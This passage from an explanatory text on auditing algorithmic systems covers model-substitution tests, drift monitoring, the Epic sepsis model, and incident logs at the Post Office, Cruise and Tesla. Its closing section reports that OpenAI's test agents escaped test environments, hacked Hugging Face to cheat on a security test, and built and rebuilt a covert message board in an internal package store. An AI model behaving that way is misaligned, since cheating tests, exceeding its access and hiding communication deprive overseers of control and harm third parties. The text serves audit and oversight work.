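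Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to the problem in 2023 by comparing dated versions of ChatGPT on fixed tasks. Later researchers have tested services that do not announce their versions. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company, that were advertised as running Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than a dollar. The companies may not have swapped the models, since compressed weights or wrongly applied settings can also change the answers. But some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have.

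Unofficial resellers did worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where it comes from, and found that researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services. Of these, 11 failed an identity check and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. They caution that a difference in behaviour does not show what caused it, and that an endpoint that passes today may fail next month.

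Regular monitoring is now cheap enough to deal with that second problem. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even with randomness set to its minimum, these prompts sometimes produce one word and sometimes the other, while most prompts produce the same first word every time. A tiny change to the model usually makes one of the two words stop appearing, so the auditor only has to check whether both still do. In laboratory tests, a year of hourly checks would have cost about $2.20, compared with $67 for the closest earlier method of similar accuracy that used only outputs.

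They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one. Two more may reflect a similar swap, and the other five have no public explanation. The method is designed to detect any change, however small, so an alarm is a reason to ask questions and repeat tests. About a quarter of the endpoints in a wider survey yielded no suitable prompts.

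### When only some requests go to another model

A company can make substitution much harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the two-sample test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate expected if every answer had come from the original model.

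Honest companies choose different settings for the same model, so many will fail if an auditor compares them all with one reference set-up. If the auditor allows for all reasonable set-ups, the test may miss real substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that two earlier tests, when adjusted in this way and given 200 short answers, never caught a company that swapped the model on 10% of requests.

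Their own method relies on the fact that honest settings tend to shift a whole batch of answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. The auditor corrects for the general shift and counts the unlikely answers that remain. Across 26 endpoints they classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test set-up, 200 requests were enough to catch a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, for under $0.16 in fees.

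The method performed worst when the substitute came from the claimed model's own family. When a previous release, served from its developer's platform, stood in for the current one and gave long answers, the detection rate stayed at or below 7%, even with a quarter of 400 requests going to the old release. This should worry auditors because an older release of the same model is a natural choice for a company that wants to save money quietly.

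The method also requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, which rules it out for closed models unless the developer cooperates. A company that recognises test prompts could send those to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

### Approving changes in advance

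If every change required a new audit, developers would have a reason to put off even useful updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But a predetermined change control plan lets it get approval for specified changes when it first applies.

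FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing it, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The changes should be few, specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use. If a manufacturer departs from an approved plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

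A plan of this kind would have stopped the bank's July change. Suppose the agreed plan had allowed any cut-off between 0.25 and 0.35, as long as the impact ratio on the previous six months' applications stayed above 0.80. At 0.25 the ratio was 0.77, so the bank would have had to keep the old cut-off or go back to the auditor.

One such plan was used to update Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from scans. Its maker added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as inputs to the second version. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, ran both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). The plan required them to show that the new version was not worse by ten percentage points or more. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34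 for the original, and was also slightly better at ruling the disease out. Both differences could be due to chance, but the results were good enough to exclude a ten-point drop.

Ten points is a generous margin. If the company compared a third version only with the second, and a fourth only with the third, small losses could add up. An auditor should ask the company to compare every version with the original as well. Each time the company reuses the same 300 patients, it also gets another chance to pass by luck.

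*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one of these plans. The study's researchers could not identify why so few manufacturers had adopted them.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the technical file. But as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes, the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A vendor might try to qualify for this exception with a phrase such as "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy", which would allow almost any change.

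### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions on which they depend and lapse automatically when a condition fails. In the loan example, the auditor could attach conditions like these:

| Finding | Depends on | After the July change |
|---|---|---|
| The bank approved women at 86% of the rate for men | Version 3, cut-off of 0.30 | Lapsed |
| All 200 website applications without an income figure went to a loan officer | Scoring program, website form | Still in force |

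The second finding is still valid because the program sets these applications aside before the cut-off is applied. It would no longer be valid if the vendor rewrote the program, even if the weights and the cut-off stayed the same.

A lapsed finding may still be true, but nobody has checked it for the current system. The bank may be able to renew it with an afternoon's recount. For changes that need more work, Brundage and colleagues suggest reviews triggered by events such as a new release or a serious incident, automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest, and periodic deep examination of slower-changing matters such as company governance.

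It is hard to decide which changes to a system should make an audit finding lapse. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o often combined many minor adjustments, and a finding that lapsed with every update would seldom have been in force. If only important changes counted, someone would have to judge their importance beforehand, and OpenAI misjudged the April 2025 update. A sensible compromise is to repeat a short, fixed set of tests after every change and let the finding lapse if the results move by more than an agreed amount. This would still miss any behaviour that the tests don't cover, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy.

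Conditions are also useless if nobody learns that they have failed. The bank's contract should require the vendor to announce changes, and the bank could use the 50 invented applications to check that it does. Neither precaution helps if a finding goes out of date while the version stays the same, for example because a recession has changed who applies for loans and who can repay them.

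## Monitoring reports and the detection of drift

A company that runs a model usually keeps track of it with a monitoring report, a regular set of figures on its inputs, outputs and results. The bank in the loan example might produce one every month, with the number of applications, the spread of scores, the approval rate and, much later, the defaults. An auditor can use these reports to look for drift, including drift that begins while every component in the version history stays the same. (An unannounced update can also shift the scores, so the auditor should rule that out first.)

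### Three kinds of change

| What changes | In the loan example | Visible without knowing who defaults? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More self-employed people apply | Yes |
| Base rate | The share of applicants who would default rises from 7% to 11% | No |
| Relation between inputs and correct answers | Interest rates rise, and a level of debt that used to be safe becomes dangerous | No |

The bank has each applicant's details and score on the day of the application, so it can detect a change in inputs almost at once. It needs repayment records to detect the other two changes, because they concern who would default.

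The base rate often moves because one of the other two has moved. It is an average of the default rates of different kinds of applicant, weighted by how many of each apply. It rises if riskier people apply, which a good model will predict, or if the same people become riskier, which the model will miss. An auditor who knows only that defaults have gone up can't tell which has happened.

### The population stability index

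Credit analysts most often measure a change in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compare each band's share of applicants now (*p*) with its share when the vendor developed the model (*q*). The index is the sum of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*) over all the bands.

| Score band | Share at development | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
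| Low risk | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.30/0.50) = 0.102 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.139 |
| **Total** | | | **0.24** |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another.

Analysts customarily treat an index below 0.1 as stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate change worth investigating, and anything higher as a major shift. Others use a single alarm at 0.2, which *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) calls the standard industry setting. An index of 0.24 can therefore trigger an alarm at one bank but count as a moderate change at another. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that these rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically.

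A fixed threshold does not adjust for the number of applicants. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring in which the data never changed. With 50 people a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 people it did so on about 12 days, and with 250 on fewer than one. Each of Singh's ten bands should hold about five people out of 50, but by chance one may hold two and another nine. The bank received 10,000 applications in six months, or about 55 a day, so a daily index would be useless, but a monthly one should be fairly steady.

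*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a very small band can also dominate the total. A band that grows from 0.5% of applicants to 8% adds 0.21 by itself. The paper turns the index into a statistical test that accounts for sample size. But with hundreds of thousands of applicants, such a test will flag changes too small to matter, so an auditor needs to know both how large a change is and whether chance could explain it.

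Analysts can calculate the index for each input as well as for the score. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2007–2016 with those from 2018. The index was 0.33 for the share of available credit that borrowers were using, 0.15 for the interest rate and only 0.01 for annual income. An analyst can use these figures to choose which inputs to investigate, but *CredWise* cautions that they do not establish that the model got worse or why the inputs changed.

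### A high index with sound predictions, and the reverse

Suppose for now that the bank eventually learned whether each applicant would have defaulted. In the first scenario below, an advertising campaign attracts riskier applicants. In the second, the same kinds of people apply as before, but a jump in interest rates hits homeowners with large mortgages, whom the model had scored as safe.

| | At development | After the campaign | After the rate rise |
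|---|---|---|---|
| Low band: share, default rate | 50%, 2% | 30%, 2% | 50%, 12% |
| Medium band: share, default rate | 30%, 8% | 30%, 8% | 30%, 10% |
| High band: share, default rate | 20%, 20% | 40%, 20% | 20%, 9% |
| Overall default rate | 7.4% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Stability index | – | 0.24 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

The index is high after the campaign, even though people in each band default exactly as often as the model predicts. It is zero after the rate rise, but the "low-risk" applicants are now the most likely to default. The overall default rate is almost the same in both scenarios, so it wouldn't help the auditor tell them apart.

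The last row shows the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random ranking scores 0.5 on average. After the rate rise, the model ranks applicants slightly worse than chance.

The AUC also slips after the campaign, from 0.75 to 0.71, even though the model is as right about each applicant as before. The mix of applicants has changed, so more of them fall into the same band, where the model can't separate them. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) found that this kind of movement is common. Xu studied a model that predicts which borrowers will pay off their loans early, using data on 1.3 million American mortgages. With the relation between scores and early repayment held fixed, changes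 in the mix of loans, the number of repayments and chance reproduced about 78% of the monthly variance in AUC in 2004–2015, and 70% from 2016 on. The estimates are rough (the second could be anywhere from 48% to 100%), but an auditor should not treat one bad month of AUC as proof that a model is failing.

Xu's remedy is to test separately each month whether the number of early repayments matched the forecast and whether, given that number, the loans with the highest scores were the ones repaid early. In the later period, the test of the number of repayments raised an alarm in January 2018. The main test of the relation between scores and early repayment raised none, although a second test detected some weakening in April. Nobody had retrained the model since 2015.

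If a model still ranks applicants well but every default rate is twice the forecast, the bank can rescale the scores. Until it does, its cut-off of 0.30 will let through applicants whose real risk is far higher. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which the ranking was intact but the probabilities no longer matched the base rate, and recommends evaluating a rescaling before retraining. If the model no longer ranks applicants well, rescaling won't help and the vendor has to rebuild it.

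### Waiting for outcomes

Banks use the stability index, despite its faults, because outcomes arrive late. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% over the next 12 months. It has to wait a year to find out whether about five of them defaulted. Even then the evidence may be weak, because if the model were right, chance alone would produce nine or more defaults about 6% of the time.

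When the index changes, an analyst has to find out why. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats several recent credit enquiries as a warning sign. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit file for marketing purposes, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. Two inputs can also drift in opposite directions and leave the average score unchanged, so the auditor should ask for each input's index.

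Even when outcomes arrive quickly, someone has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. *KAISEN* (2026) tests a monitor for clinical models that adds up small deviations until they pass a threshold. At one setting, it detected 40 of 48 deliberately inserted changes, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest cut false alarms by more than a factor of five, but increased the average delay from roughly 1,800 patients to 3,400. A monitoring report with no alarms may reflect a high threshold, so the auditor needs to know where the company set it.

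### Outcomes seen only for approved applicants

The missing outcomes of rejected applicants, which already limit the measurement of bias, also make it much harder to detect when a model starts to overrate risk than when it starts to underrate it. When the model underrates risk, the bank makes bad loans and eventually sees the defaults. But if it starts to overrate the risk of agency nurses, for example, the bank rejects them and never gets the repayment records that would show the error. The only sign is a lower approval rate for nurses, which the bank will notice only if it tracks approvals by occupation.

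A change of cut-off can also look like a change in the model. When the bank moved its cut-off from 0.30 to 0.25 in July, it stopped lending to the riskiest people it used to approve. Defaults among its new borrowers should fall even if the model hasn't improved, so the auditor should compare defaults within the same score bands before and after July. Approving a small random sample of applicants the bank would otherwise reject would also help.

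### Outcomes that the model's own alerts change

Doctors act on a model's predictions to prevent the predicted outcomes, which can make the model appear less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into septic shock without treatment, and doctors prevent 30 of those cases. The records then contain 10 cases among 100 alerts, so the model's precision appears to be 10% instead of 40%, and it would appear even lower if doctors prevented more cases.

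*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent precision differed from its true value by about 65%. A hospital that relied on the apparent figures might switch off a model that was saving lives.

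A hospital could avoid the problem by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, but that is hard to defend once doctors rely on them. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases treatment prevented and add them back to the count. Their method recovered the true figures in the simulations. In a real hospital, it depends on a sound estimate of the treatment's effect and on the untestable assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced both who was treated and how they fared.

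A model can also look accurate because its use helped cause the outcomes it predicted. If a bank charges applicants with high risk scores more interest, the extra cost may push some of them into default and make the scores look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to give radiotherapy only to the cancer patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated. If they would have benefited most, they now die sooner, and the model ranks patients better than before. In the simple setting the paper analyses, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have improved any treatment decision. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a medical model helps patients.

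### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies health records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It also supplies a model that scores patients for the risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Epic developed the first version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals were using that version, although it had undergone little independent testing.

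In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test that needed only the model's scores and the patients' records. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The researchers defined sepsis much as Medicare and the federal Centers for Disease Control do. They also left out scores that came after a clinician had already intervened, since an alert at that point is of little use. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* and Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* give the main results:

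| Measure | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 2,552 (7% of stays) |
| AUC | 0.63, against the 0.76–0.83 that Epic reported |
| Patients with an alert (a score of 6 or more) | 18% |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 (67%) |
| Chance that a patient with an alert had sepsis | 12% |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged that had not received timely antibiotics | 183 (7%) |

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case of sepsis.

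The study did not compare one period with another, so the gap between the two AUC figures is not evidence of drift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap mainly to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. Singh did not consider Epic's analysis wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

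Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also reports Epic's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Identifying the 183 patients would be a real benefit, but the hospital would have had to handle nearly 38 alerts for each of them.

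van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest another possible reason for low accuracy in studies like this one, which is that alerts may have prevented some of the predicted cases. That could explain only part of the result at Michigan. The model missed 1,709 cases, so for it to have really caught four cases in five, about 6,800 patients with alerts would have had to be heading for sepsis. There were only about 6,900 alerted stays in total.

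*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* provides better evidence on sepsis models that have actually drifted. It tested a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it.

### Alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

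In April 2020, Michigan turned off the Epic model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
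| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so their remaining patients were sicker on average, and the share with an alert would have risen even if the model was working perfectly. But sending healthier patients home can't increase the total number of alerts, which rose by 43%. The extra alerts must have come from new patients or from patients whose condition or treatment had changed.

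The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the model may have been correctly flagging very ill people or mistaking COVID-19 for the bacterial infections that sepsis routines are designed for. The monitoring figures could show that something had changed, and Michigan had grounds to pause the alerts without knowing which explanation was right. The customary index would have been a poor guide because, with just two bands, "alert" and "no alert", it comes to 0.10, barely a moderate change.

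### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

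False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. At Michigan, the study also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available and the model could score them reliably.

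The new model's alerts were live during the study, which may have inflated its accuracy. The definition of sepsis required orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. The researchers found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided the problem by running the new version silently for almost six months in 2024, with the scores hidden from clinicians. This kept alerts from affecting patients' outcomes, but it works only until the hospital turns the alerts on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis and reported AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same model and patients. The AUC for the definition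 the hospitals had used to train the model fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a common test when doctors suspect sepsis. A weekly check found no drift.

These results are a reason for an auditor to use a single definition of the outcome when comparing two monitoring reports. If a hospital changed its definition from one year to the next, the AUC could move by nearly a tenth with no change in the model or the patients.

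### What US bank regulators recommend

US bank regulators recommend that banks do this kind of local checking on the models they buy. Their revised guidance, SR 26-2, dated 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. It accepts that vendors may withhold their code and recommends two kinds of checking that a bank can do itself.

A bank can check a model through outcomes analysis, such as comparing old scores with repayments, and through ongoing monitoring of whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. If results stay outside the bank's limits, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The bank may also add an "overlay", a correction to the model's output that doesn't require the vendor's code.

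The guidance is not binding, so the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover the bank's chatbot. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the OCC, which regulates national banks, mentions a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In the same notice, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

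SR 26-2 doesn't specify a drift index, a threshold or a reporting schedule, so an auditor can't fail a bank for an index value of 0.24. The auditor can still check whether the bank set its limits before it saw the figures, and how the bank responded the last time the model crossed one.

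## Incident logs and the tracing of systemic failure

When a model crosses one of its limits, someone at the bank should write down what happened and what the bank did about it in the incident log, a record of failures and near misses that people write or select. An event log automatically records what a system did. The bank's event log has a line for every application, whether or not anything went wrong, with the time, model version, inputs, score and decision.

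An auditor needs both the event log and the incident log. The event log covers nearly everything but does not mark which lines are failures. The incident log is short and readable, but it contains only what somebody noticed and chose to record.

### From complaints to a shared cause

Suppose 40 applicants complain that the bank wrongly rejected them in March or April. The auditor first groups the complaints by anything they might share, such as branch, occupation or model version, and finds that 30 of the 40 applicants have a blank entry in the same field of their credit bureau file.

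The auditor then builds a timeline from the date of each decision rather than the date of the complaint, which may come weeks later. The earliest of the 30 decisions was made on 2 March. The bank's version history has no entry for that week, but the bureau changed the format of that field on 1 March.

This is suggestive, but it would mean little if three-quarters of all applicants had a blank entry there. The auditor therefore has to look at applications that led to no complaint, which are only in the event log:

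| | Blank entry: rejected | No blank entry: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 96 of 300 (32%) | 960 of 3,000 (32%) |
| March–April | 195 of 300 (65%) | 960 of 3,000 (32%) |

Rejections doubled for applicants with a blank entry and did not change for anyone else, so a general tightening of credit can't be the reason. The auditor can confirm the cause without seeing the vendor's program by resubmitting some of the rejected applications with a zero in place of the blank. If the scores improve, the program is probably treating a blank as a missed payment.

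The table also shows that the bank rejected 99 more people with blank entries than in the previous two months. At most 30 of them complained. If the bank had settled the complaints one at a time, it would have left the fault in place and never contacted the people who hadn't complained.

### Why counts need a measure of exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles driven or loans decided. Ten crashes in a million miles and ten crashes in a hundred million miles are very different records. But dividing by exposure is not enough if companies differ in how many of their own failures they find. Suppose two companies run driverless taxis:

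| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 5 million |
| Dangerous errors | 50 | 100 |
| Share the company detects and records | 90% | 10% |
| Errors in the incident log | 45 | 10 |
| Recorded errors per million miles | 4.5 | 2 |
| Actual errors per million miles | 5 | 20 |

Company A has the higher recorded incident count and rate, although its taxis make dangerous errors a quarter as often as Company B's. A regulator who acted on these figures would punish A for looking carefully and discourage B from starting to look. An auditor therefore needs both the mileage and an estimate of the log's coverage (the share of relevant incidents that it includes). One way to estimate coverage is to check a random sample of trips from the event log for errors and see how many of those errors are in the incident log.

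### The Post Office's known errors

Failure to share an incident log did serious harm in the case of Horizon, an ordinary accounting system without AI that the UK Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to make good any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of those cases.

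Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept tickets for individual problems. It also kept a Known Error Log, in which support staff described recurring faults, their symptoms and workarounds. The staff had therefore already done some of an auditor's work of grouping problems by fault.

Such records allowed Fujitsu to find earlier cases of a fault discovered at Dalmellington, in Scotland. In October 2015 a subpostmaster there transferred £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not move on when she pressed a key, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. It then showed her as £24,000 short. Fujitsu searched for the same pattern and found 112 occurrences at 88 branches, going back to 2010. Most had been corrected at the time, but a subpostmaster with an unexplained loss in 2012 had no way to find out that other branches had the same problem.

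This was disastrous in court, because English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held that evidence. Before the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, the defence's computing expert asked for the Known Error Log. The defence never received it, and Misra went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had not told the courts about bugs he knew of.

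The log was disclosed in a civil case brought by 555 claimants, after the Post Office had resisted releasing it. The claimants' expert matched entries in the log and the tickets to branches and dates. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that Horizon had contained numerous bugs that could cause shortfalls and had done so on many occasions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

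The Post Office's expert in the civil case argued that bugs were far too rare, across millions of monthly branch accounts, to explain the claimants' losses. The judge rejected this analysis. If a bug caused a shortfall in only one monthly account in 10,000, for example, there would still be 300 such shortfalls in three million accounts. The claimants were in court because they had shortfalls nobody could explain, so they were not a random sample of branches. Bugs could have caused many of their shortfalls even if bugs were very rare overall.

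A known-error log lists only the faults someone has recognised. If the Post Office had disclosed Horizon's log and a subpostmaster had found no matching entry, that would have been weak evidence that Horizon was working correctly.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, an order from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving. The order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it had switched off by then. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag. Operators of driverless cars must also report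 less serious crashes monthly.

Companies' incident counts are hard to compare when the companies learn of incidents in different ways. NHTSA's first release of data on driver assistance, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months, of which Tesla had reported 273, Honda 90 and Subaru 10. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Honda learned of crashes mainly when owners complained. NHTSA warned that the figures were not adjusted for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far they had driven. The data therefore can't show whether Tesla's system was more dangerous than Honda's. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their written account of a crash as confidential, and Tesla has done so routinely. Without those accounts, outsiders can't group the crashes by what went wrong.

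An incident report can also omit the most important event. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first written reports to NHTSA left it out. In meetings with officials, staff played a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and a poor internet connection at times interrupted the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and separately agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

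The missing detail also pointed to a systemic failure. Cruise's software had misread the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after side impacts. Every Cruise taxi ran the same software, and the company recalled all 950. An auditor with only the written reports would have seen an unlucky crash that another driver had started. Auditors therefore have reason to request the video and sensor records behind at least a sample of incident reports, including those in which someone else appears to be at fault.

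The parties in *Benavides v. Tesla* disputed whether the event record still existed. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. Within minutes, the car sent a package of crash data to Tesla and then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs asked Tesla for this data for years without getting it. They then hired a specialist, who used traces recovered from the car's computer to prove that the upload had happened, and Tesla found the data on its servers. Tesla's lawyers told the court that the company had been clumsy but had not deliberately hidden anything.

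The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected obstacles ahead. In August 2025 a jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. The plaintiffs got the evidence only because they had physical access to the car. A rejected loan applicant has no such access, because the bank or the vendor holds every copy of the record.

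### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had plenty of event records but was slow to recognise the incident in them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

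OpenAI had investigated one of those signs. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an outage on 4 July led the company to discover that agents had compromised an internal store of software packages and were using it as a message board. OpenAI cleared the messages, patched the flaw by 6 July and, believing it had fixed the problem, resumed training. Two days later the agents rebuilt the message board by a different method.

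The company had fixed one security gap, but the agents still tended to look for others. OpenAI later traced the behaviour back to May and, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports, concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as intended) as of security. Filing incidents by what the agents were trying to do, rather than by the software flaw involved, would have kept the July episodes together in the log instead of splitting them across categories.

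In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the outside scrutiny that followed as thin. They write that three researchers carried out the only external investigation in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers worked on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators' own report, confirms each of these points. The investigators were two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The report adds that OpenAI did not pay them and that OpenAI's own researchers could not query the model either. The word "sole" needs a small qualification, because OpenAI also engaged advisers, including the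 security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

### What the investigators had to work with

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how much damage occurred, how well OpenAI had investigated, and what remedies it planned. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, so the investigators could not trace the failure to its source.

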